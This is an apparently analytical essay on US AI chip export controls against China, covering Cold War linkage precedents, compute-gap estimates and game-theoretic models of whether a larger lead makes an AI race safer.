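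In October 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger tried to settle the matter quietly by giving Jackson written assurances, based on private talks with Soviet leaders, that emigration would become easier. Jackson announced the understanding publicly and said he expected 60,000 visas a year. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko denied in a letter to Kissinger that Moscow had promised any such increase, and the Soviet press published the letter in December. President Ford signed the amendment into law on 3 January 1975. Eleven days later Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the 1972 agreement into force.

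The amendment may not have been the only reason for the refusal. JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S* reports a letter in which more than 100 Soviet Jews blamed another measure, Congress's cap on American export credits to the Soviet Union. The cap was $300 million over four years, according to JTA's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade*. In the earlier formula, Jackson's publicity raised *c*, the loss from complying, while the cap lowered *p*, the loss from doing without the deal. Either change would have made refusal more attractive.

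The effect on emigration is also unclear. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975, but the fall had begun before the law passed. In 1979, with the law still in force, about 51,000 left.

The arms talks continued despite the trade dispute. Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok in November 1974, between Jackson's announcement and the Soviet refusal, and agreed that each country could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) contains documents on both negotiations from those months. Moscow gave up a trade deal it wanted when the deal required a public concession on how it treated its own citizens, but it kept negotiating on missiles, where the United States was offering to limit its own forces.

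### The Soviet nuclear cut-off of China

In the third case, the Soviet Union was the one withholding technology. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to explain why it had first given China so much. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev needed Mao Zedong's support against rivals in Moscow and gave China nuclear technology in return. In October 1957 he promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints, and equipment for enriching uranium. China in turn publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*.

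Khrushchev began to regret the promise in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Quemoy without telling him first. China then delayed handing over an American missile that had landed on its territory without exploding, and when the missile reached Moscow, a crucial sensor was missing. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership told Beijing that it would not send the bomb model for now. Its *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gave a different reason, which was that the United States and Britain might abandon talks with Moscow on a nuclear test ban if they learned of the transfer. The letter promised to keep helping China's nuclear industry, to decide again in about two years, and to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons in a war.

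China could do nothing to obtain the model, because the Soviet Union's later decision would depend on how the Western governments behaved. Shen and Xia think that Khrushchev at first intended the refusal only as a warning. If so, the warning included no demand. Mao responded by deciding that China would develop the bomb alone. Relations deteriorated further, and by 23 August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home.

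The withdrawal hurt China's nuclear program. Only nine of the 30 nuclear plants and other facilities that the Soviet Union had agreed to help build were complete that September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. But Soviet engineers had already helped China with every stage from uranium mining to warhead design. The Chinese leadership planned to have the bomb in eight years and named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter.

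Shen and Xia conclude that the cut-off may have slowed the programme considerably and may also have strengthened Mao's resolve. They argue that China could not have tested in 1964 without earlier Soviet aid. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that China did not depend on Soviet help, but that is hard to believe, because the programme's first reactor was built under Soviet supervision. A Soviet diplomat who was in Beijing at the time later called the refusal a blunder, because it came too late to stop the bomb and left Moscow with no leverage.

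That loss of leverage mattered in 1963, when the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. China denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the three countries' monopoly, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. It also stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, until 1992. Joining did not require China to give up its arsenal, because the treaty lets countries that tested before 1967 keep their weapons.

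China might have refused both the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty even if Soviet help had continued. Mao had wanted a bomb from the start, and the test ban prohibited the kind of test that China was preparing. France, which already had the bomb, also rejected the test ban and, like China, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Countries that are late to a technology have their own reasons to oppose limits on it. But if the Soviet Union had still been supplying China in 1963, it could at least have threatened to stop.

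### What the target could do instead

Japan's leaders had a shrinking stock of fuel, no way of making enough of it, and foreign oilfields within reach of their navy. The chip controls put China under less time pressure, because a shortage of chips slows the growth of its AI industry without halting its economy or armed forces. China would also gain little by seizing Taiwan's chip factories, which cannot run for long without foreign machines, parts and software. But a war that shut those factories would also cut off most of America's supply of advanced chips. The more certain Beijing is that it will never be allowed to buy those chips, the less it would expect to lose from such a war.

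Chinese leaders would feel more pressure to act quickly if they came to believe that a lead of a few months in AI could permanently settle the balance of power. Waiting might then seem as dangerous to them as it did to Japan's leaders in 1941. Otherwise, China is more likely to respond as it did in 1960, when Soviet supplies stopped. It already had engineers and partly built factories then, as it did when the chip controls began, so the obvious course was to make the withheld technology at home.

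The Cold War treaties also suggest that an AI agreement is easier to reach if it can be kept separate from the embargo. A hotline for AI incidents can exist beside chip controls, as SALT existed beside CoCom, because neither side needs the other's chips to use it. A limit on training would be harder to separate. The missile treaties limited weapons that both countries already had, while a training limit would cover the use of the chips that the United States is withholding. China would be accepting a limit on its compute while the United States was already restricting it, and would almost certainly want the agreement to settle the ban's future. Washington would then have to attempt linkage again, and the failure of the 1972 trade agreement is a reason to do so in private and with a larger reward.

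## How much the controls take from China, and for how long

What the United States could gain by withholding chips depends on how badly China needs them and how soon it can manage without them. Estimates of the shortage vary widely, largely because some analysts measure the chips China makes, while others measure the chips its companies can use or the models they train. To compare different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing.

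### The chips China makes and the chips it uses

China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, according to Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His article doesn't explain how he got the figure, but a calculation by the research group Epoch AI comes fairly close. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about a seventh as much computing as Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two ratios gives Huawei roughly 4% of the computing power Nvidia produces. Counting Google's and Amazon's chips would lower the percentage, and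 counting Huawei's Chinese competitors would raise it.

The gap in the compute that companies can use is much smaller. The China analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. With Chinese chips alone, Chinese companies would have roughly a twenty-fifth of American compute. They have about an eighth, mostly because they also use foreign chips that they bought before the controls or under looser rules, smuggled in, or rented abroad. This comparison is rough, because it sets one year's output against chips accumulated over several years, but it suggests that well over half of China's AI compute still comes from American-designed chips.

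The controls are only one cause of the shortage. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers were also short of capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, four and a half times as much per year. Cass, in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder*, credits the controls for the fall in China's share of AI computing power from 33% to 14% since October 2022 and the rise in America's from 51% to 74%. But ChatGPT came out the month after the first controls, and the American spending boom that followed would have changed these shares anyway. McGuire told Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that without the controls Chinese state subsidies would have paid for some of the world's largest data centres. The two causes are hard to separate, because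 companies have less reason to raise money for chips they can't buy.

A leading model needs tens of thousands of chips working together, so the size of a country's largest data centres matters as well as its total compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each Horinger building and estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three of them appeared to be running.

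Cottier and Bye worked out which chips the buildings held from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after Huawei sold them. They estimated that the buildings held about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

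### The lead in months

The lead in models looks much smaller. McGuire put it at eight months in 2026, Wang at six to nine, and Mallaby at three to six. These figures are mostly judgments, and they depend on the tests of ability used and on how much the person estimating knows about unreleased models. After Washington tightened the controls in November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) and *AI* (Parekh 2026) both gave nine months as the possible new figure. Parekh notes that American companies were also trying to stop distillation, in which Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones and so narrow the lead without extra chips.

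A sevenfold shortage of compute can put a country only months behind. Suppose that each year leading developers use four times as much compute, and better methods let them get three times as much out of each unit. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A rival that knows the same methods but has only 1/*k* of the compute will reach any given level log *k* / log 12 years later. With a seventh of the compute, it is just over nine months behind. With a fiftieth (McGuire's 2%), it is 19 months behind. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18–24 months. On these assumptions, that would require cutting China off from nearly all foreign chips, because each halving of its compute adds only a little over three months.

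### Smuggled and rented chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about five times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings. The figure comes from the firm's own supply-chain data, which consistently show more chips leaving the factories than data centres outside China report having.

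Nanos and colleagues also offer public evidence from trade statistics. When a server made in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, its shipping destination, while China records an import from Taiwan, where it was made. The server imports that China reports from Taiwan are worth 75 times the exports that Taiwan reports to China. In the Indonesian and Malaysian figures, the average server costs $350,000–450,000, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign that many contain AI chips. They estimate the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

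Trade statistics from two countries rarely match, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that China can legally buy, so much of the 75-fold difference may have an innocent explanation. The price is better evidence, but it does not show which chips a server contains, and a server full of licensed H200s would also be expensive. On the other hand, the $11 billion leaves out rented chips, and Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

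$11 billion would buy about 27,000 servers at $400,000 each. If every server held eight B300s, together they would have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The true amount is lower if some were ordinary servers or held older chips. Far fewer banned chips have been observed directly. Liu reported in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that an Israeli security firm had found 32 B300s through systems linked to China Telecom's network. This confirms that some banned chips get through but doesn't show how many.

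Renting was simpler, because until November 2026 it was mostly legal. McGuire told Mallaby that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could train a model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without breaking any law. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put Chinese access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. On Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei, China's biggest chip designer, will produce the equivalent of only about 750,000 H100s in all of 2026. The new remote-access rule therefore threatens more compute than Huawei can supply in a year. Rented compute is also the easiest kind to take away, provided the cloud company knows who its customer is.

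### What Huawei can replace

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, both in the performance of its chips and in the total compute it produces. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, designs that do more calculations with less precise numbers, and systems that link 8,192 chips. Systems that large can't have fast connections between all their chips, so Huawei gives neighbouring chips faster connections than distant ones. It also plans to stack layers of circuits in 2030, but Nvidia may do so two years earlier with better layers.

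Huawei's chips are already good enough for some work. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek announced that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, answers began after a median wait of 277 milliseconds and then arrived at about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second. DeepSeek said its business had proved that Chinese chips could provide a high-quality service, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

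These speeds benefited from caching: DeepSeek's system could reuse earlier results for 97.2% of its input, so the chips only had to process the rest. The announcement was also about running a finished model. Dividing millions of separate requests among weaker chips is much easier than making tens of thousands of chips train one model together, so DeepSeek's success is only weak evidence that China can train leading models on Huawei's chips.

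### The H200s in Hong Kong

On 20 November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and said China's own chips were probably "many years behind", AsiaOne reported. If he was right about the chips, the lack of orders needs explaining. Chinese companies may no longer want the H200, because they can run their models on Huawei's chips and would rather not depend on a supplier that Washington may cut off again. Or they may want it, but Beijing may be holding them back to protect its own chip industry.

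Most of the reporting supports the second explanation. In July, Beijing was considering letting companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half the number they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to ease a shortage of training chips while China kept pursuing self-sufficiency. A week later, Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

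The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's American licence allowed it to buy up to about 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports despite high demand, according to a Reuters story summarised in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026).

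An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so those chips could do about 80% as much computing as everything Huawei will make this year. That is a lot of compute for a government worried about falling behind to leave idle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the stockpile figure comes from unnamed sources and companies that expect rationing may ask for more than they need.

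In a negotiation over safety, Beijing's wishes would matter more than the companies'. Beijing has so far accepted a shortage of chips in order to build a domestic industry, so an offer of more H200s would probably win very little from it. But Beijing did let some in when the shortage began to hurt training, and it might value a better chip more.

### Whether chips are still a chokepoint

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint for AI. Smugglers can get them to China through other countries. Developers can use better methods instead of more chips, as DeepSeek did when it built a strong model for much less than its American competitors had spent. And the benefits of AI increasingly depend on how quickly a country puts it to use, often with small models that do not need the best chips.

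Tighter enforcement could reduce smuggling, but it can't stop developers from finding more efficient methods. These methods also help the side with more chips. If one country has 7 million chips and another has 1 million, and both learn to do twice as much with each chip, the first still has seven times the effective compute. The country with fewer chips narrows the gap only if it keeps its discovery to itself, but DeepSeek often publishes its work. The code it released in December for Huawei's chips also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies use.

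Chatham House's argument is stronger for abilities that need a fixed amount of computing. Suppose training a model that can help design a biological weapon takes 100,000 chips today and 25,000 in two years. A country with few chips will eventually be able to train one, however far ahead its rival is by then. Limiting chips therefore holds a country back for longer if it is trying to match the best models than if it is trying to reach a particular level of ability.

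Putting AI to use also takes compute, because serving more users takes more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run, so a few excellent Chinese models do not show that the controls have failed. Parrack adds that compute becomes more valuable as AI improves, because a country can use it to run more AI researchers and workers. Mallaby thinks that a country whose models are three to six months behind could make up for it by applying AI faster. McGuire agrees that speed of application matters, but says it could not make up for a gap of 18–24 months.

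### Chips now, tools later

In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projected how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms could use, at home or by renting. In the looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the tighter one, it enforces the rules on smuggling and rental and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows:

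| American compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 17 | 5 |

Washington's leverage from chips will probably grow for the next year or so if it enforces its rules, because China would lose smuggled and rented compute faster than Huawei could replace it. After that, the leverage could shrink quickly. Tighter controls would more than triple the compute gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly, but would widen it by only about two-thirds if output grows fast.

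Any particular chip also becomes less valuable as an offer as Huawei's chips improve. Huawei aims to increase performance sevenfold over two generations of Ascend chips. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so if the two steps are equal, the next generation would overtake the H200 in raw speed. To keep China interested, Washington would have to keep offering newer chips, which would give away more of its lead.

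Leverage from chipmaking tools should last longer, since China is unlikely to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, according to Somala and Bye. Tools also largely determine which column of Rhodium's table China ends up in, so Beijing has reason to want them more than any single shipment of chips. Washington would be reluctant to trade them for the same reason. A chip adds a fixed amount of compute, while a lithography machine can help make chips for many years, and each one would reduce China's need to buy American chips.

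## Whether a larger lead makes a race safer

Supporters of denial expect a longer American lead to allow more time for safety work, while opponents expect China to take more risks the further behind it falls. Political scientists debated a similar question about weapons long before anyone applied it to AI.

### When firmness works and when it frightens

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. The American political scientist Robert Jervis did much to develop the idea. His book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two models of how a rival responds to pressure.

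In what Jervis called the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it to demand more, and firmness stops it. The usual example is Hitler, who took the rest of Czechoslovakia after Britain and France let him have part of it in 1938. In the spiral model, the rival is mostly afraid. Firmness confirms its fears, so it arms. The first state knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the rival knows this too, so it concludes that only an aggressor would be arming. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

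Each model fits only some rivals, and a government that picks the wrong one makes things worse. Picking the right one is hard because an aggressor and a frightened state often behave alike. China's drive to make its own chips fits both models, as does its decision to keep most of the H200s in Hong Kong after Washington agreed to sell them. A frightened government would not want to depend on a supplier that had cut it off before, and an ambitious one would want to protect the industry it hopes to win with.

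Jervis wrote mainly about war. In a race to build powerful AI, the technology itself could also go wrong and harm both sides, which even an aggressor would want to avoid.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose to a rival. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

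Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. It would then get just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners does not pay as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win.

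Now suppose that denying the follower chips raises the lead to 0.3. The result depends on what happens to enmity:

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Denial, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Denial, enmity rises by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Denial, enmity rises by 80% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

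In this model, denial makes the race safer only if it raises the lead proportionally more than it raises enmity. In the last row, even the leader is worse off than before, because its expected payoff equals its safety level. Likewise, chip sales that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.15 would make the race safer only if they also brought enmity below 0.375.

The enmity in this calculation is the follower's, so it depends on how bad Beijing thinks losing would be. If Beijing already thinks losing would be terrible, the model supports denial, because enmity cannot go above 1 and so has little room to rise. Starting from two-thirds, it can rise by at most half, so a lead that grows by more than half makes the race safer however much resentment the controls cause. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a team could hate its rival enough to prefer a disaster to losing, which would put enmity above 1,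 but they leave that case out.

The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save 20 months, a lead of 0.2 is four months and a lead of 0.4 is eight. Nobody knows how many months it would really save, and nobody has measured enmity, so the model can show which changes matter but can't give the actual risk.

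### What makes losing worse

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why enmity might be high. First, the countries may already be rivals. The United States, for example, would presumably have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Second, the technology may be so powerful that losing would threaten a country's security. Chip controls could raise enmity in both ways, because they make relations worse and, if they work, may leave the loser further behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

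Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case in which the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it. Each side expects the other to deploy its AI anyway, so it expects the same harm from a disaster whether it deploys or waits. That harm therefore doesn't affect its decision, and even a much greater danger does not slow either side down.

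This result assumes that waiting does not make a disaster less likely. If the other side would use the extra time to be more careful, the danger no longer cancels out of the choice between racing and waiting. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of being first.

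One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the prize, which amounts to lowering enmity. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a related pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Whether such a pact can hold depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

### Luck, secrecy and a hostile rival close behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, with a parameter *m*, called "decisiveness", that sets how reliably the better performer wins. If one state outperforms another by a margin *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). With a margin of 0.2, the better performer wins about 55% of the time if *m* is 1, and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the Δ/*e* of Armstrong and colleagues' model,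 where *e* is enmity.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting a corner is more likely to change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as research becomes more predictable. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and they became more secretive and less cautious. If AI follows the same pattern, the period just before a breakthrough will be the most dangerous.

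Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer if the states turn out to be far apart, because they compete less, or more dangerous if they turn out to be close, because they take more risks. In one simulation with high enmity (0.9), open information was riskier than secrecy only when *m* was above about 6. The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners thought they were behind, so they built quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and gap, so the cases illustrate the theory but do not test it.

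Chip controls probably make China's capability harder to judge, because buyers of smuggled chips have reason to hide them. American officials could then overestimate China and race harder than they need to. But if the two countries are close and the race is decisive, the same secrecy could make the race safer.

The effect of a larger lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the follower is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the follower is fairly close, it deploys immediately, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Denying a rival chips could therefore make the race safer by leaving the rival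 too far behind to compete. The worst result would be a rival that is more hostile but still close enough to win by taking risks. This is a serious possibility with chip controls, since even a sevenfold shortage of compute may put China only about nine months behind.

The follower's safety level could matter even if the follower loses. In the example above, that level falls from 0.2 to 0.03 when the lead rises to 0.3 and enmity to 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues can ignore this because only the winner deploys anything in their model. If both countries test or deploy dangerous systems during the race, the total risk depends on both safety levels. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each side takes less care in that case, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

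### Whether the leader would use its lead

In the race model, a leader with a longer lead automatically takes more safety precautions, whereas a real government would have to decide to slow its companies down.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they fear a catastrophe very much. When the gap is larger, a leader that fears catastrophe may pause while the follower keeps racing. This supports the case for a lead, but the follower could still cause a catastrophe.

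Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much such a pause could achieve. The follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, fewer new ideas are left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The risk of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 29% if the leader pauses for those 12 months. Gan then tries several ways of holding the follower back:

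| Change to the follower | Months to catch up | Risk if the leader pauses for 12 months | Risk if the leader pauses as long as it safely can |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Its own research 25% slower | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

The hardware restrictions in the second and third rows reduce the risk by about five percentage points, but by only about one if the leader does not use the extra time to pause. Stopping ideas from leaking helps more than either restriction. These figures come from an illustrative scenario. Gan keeps the value of winning and losing fixed, so the restrictions cannot make the follower more hostile in the model. The model also assumes that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one finishes. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause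 by both countries is 79% instead of 7%.

Safety also depends on when the leader slows down. In Gan's model, a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader near the end of the race, when AI is most capable, and lets a careless follower catch up.

In Gan's model, denial could also have mixed effects on an agreement to pause. It could leave the follower with less compute, which would make cheating easier to deter. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up by cheating, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring a follower with less compute. But denial could raise the leader's expected share of control after a race. If that share rises from 50% to 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date at which the agreement can hold moves from month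 18.9 to month 2.9.

A longer pause also requires the leading country's own companies to stop racing each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team. If both teams are American, denying chips to China does not increase that lead. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. One company slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less. Six American companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

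American politics gives reasons to expect either outcome. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how officials and companies cite competition with China to argue against safety rules. In May 2025, for example, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that supporters defended as necessary to stay ahead, though it never became law. But according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development in September 2026, and the heads of other leading AI companies soon voiced support.

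Fudenberg and Koh's own model raises a difficulty for denial. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady pace, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, they can't both keep racing, because a leader gains by slowing down. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Under restraint, the leader first slows or stops while the follower catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. In one example, a leader that slows down when its rival never does ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, which is enough to make it race.

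A leader that uses up its lead in this way ends up level with its rival. That conflicts with Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, and a government with that aim will struggle to convince Beijing that it would ever let China catch up.

### Theft, sabotage and attack

The follower in these models can only race or wait, but a real state that falls behind has other options. It can steal the leader's AI models or methods, sabotage its data centres, or attack them. Chip controls make theft more attractive, because stealing a trained model saves a country the compute needed to train one. A lead in chips therefore protects the leader less than it seems to if its companies have poor security.

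In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect sabotage to be a central part of the competition. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one country came close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would have reason to stop it. The country might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the rest. Rivals could covertly interfere with training, then launch cyberattacks, and as a last resort physically attack data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation.

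*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes strict control of AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues think all major countries share this interest, so China could in principle help enforce the controls. The great powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. If this is right, a very large American lead is less useful than it looks, because China would try to stop the United States before it could use the lead to dominate.

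There is some historical evidence that states consider such attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Japan did attack the United States in 1941, but it was already at war in China and running out of oil.

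*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance and cyber-defence could weaken MAIM by making AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A country also has to decide when a rival's project has become threatening enough to stop, and it can easily mistake ordinary commercial training for a bid for dominance. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries warn each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them. This transparency would require the kind of cooperation that chip controls may make harder.

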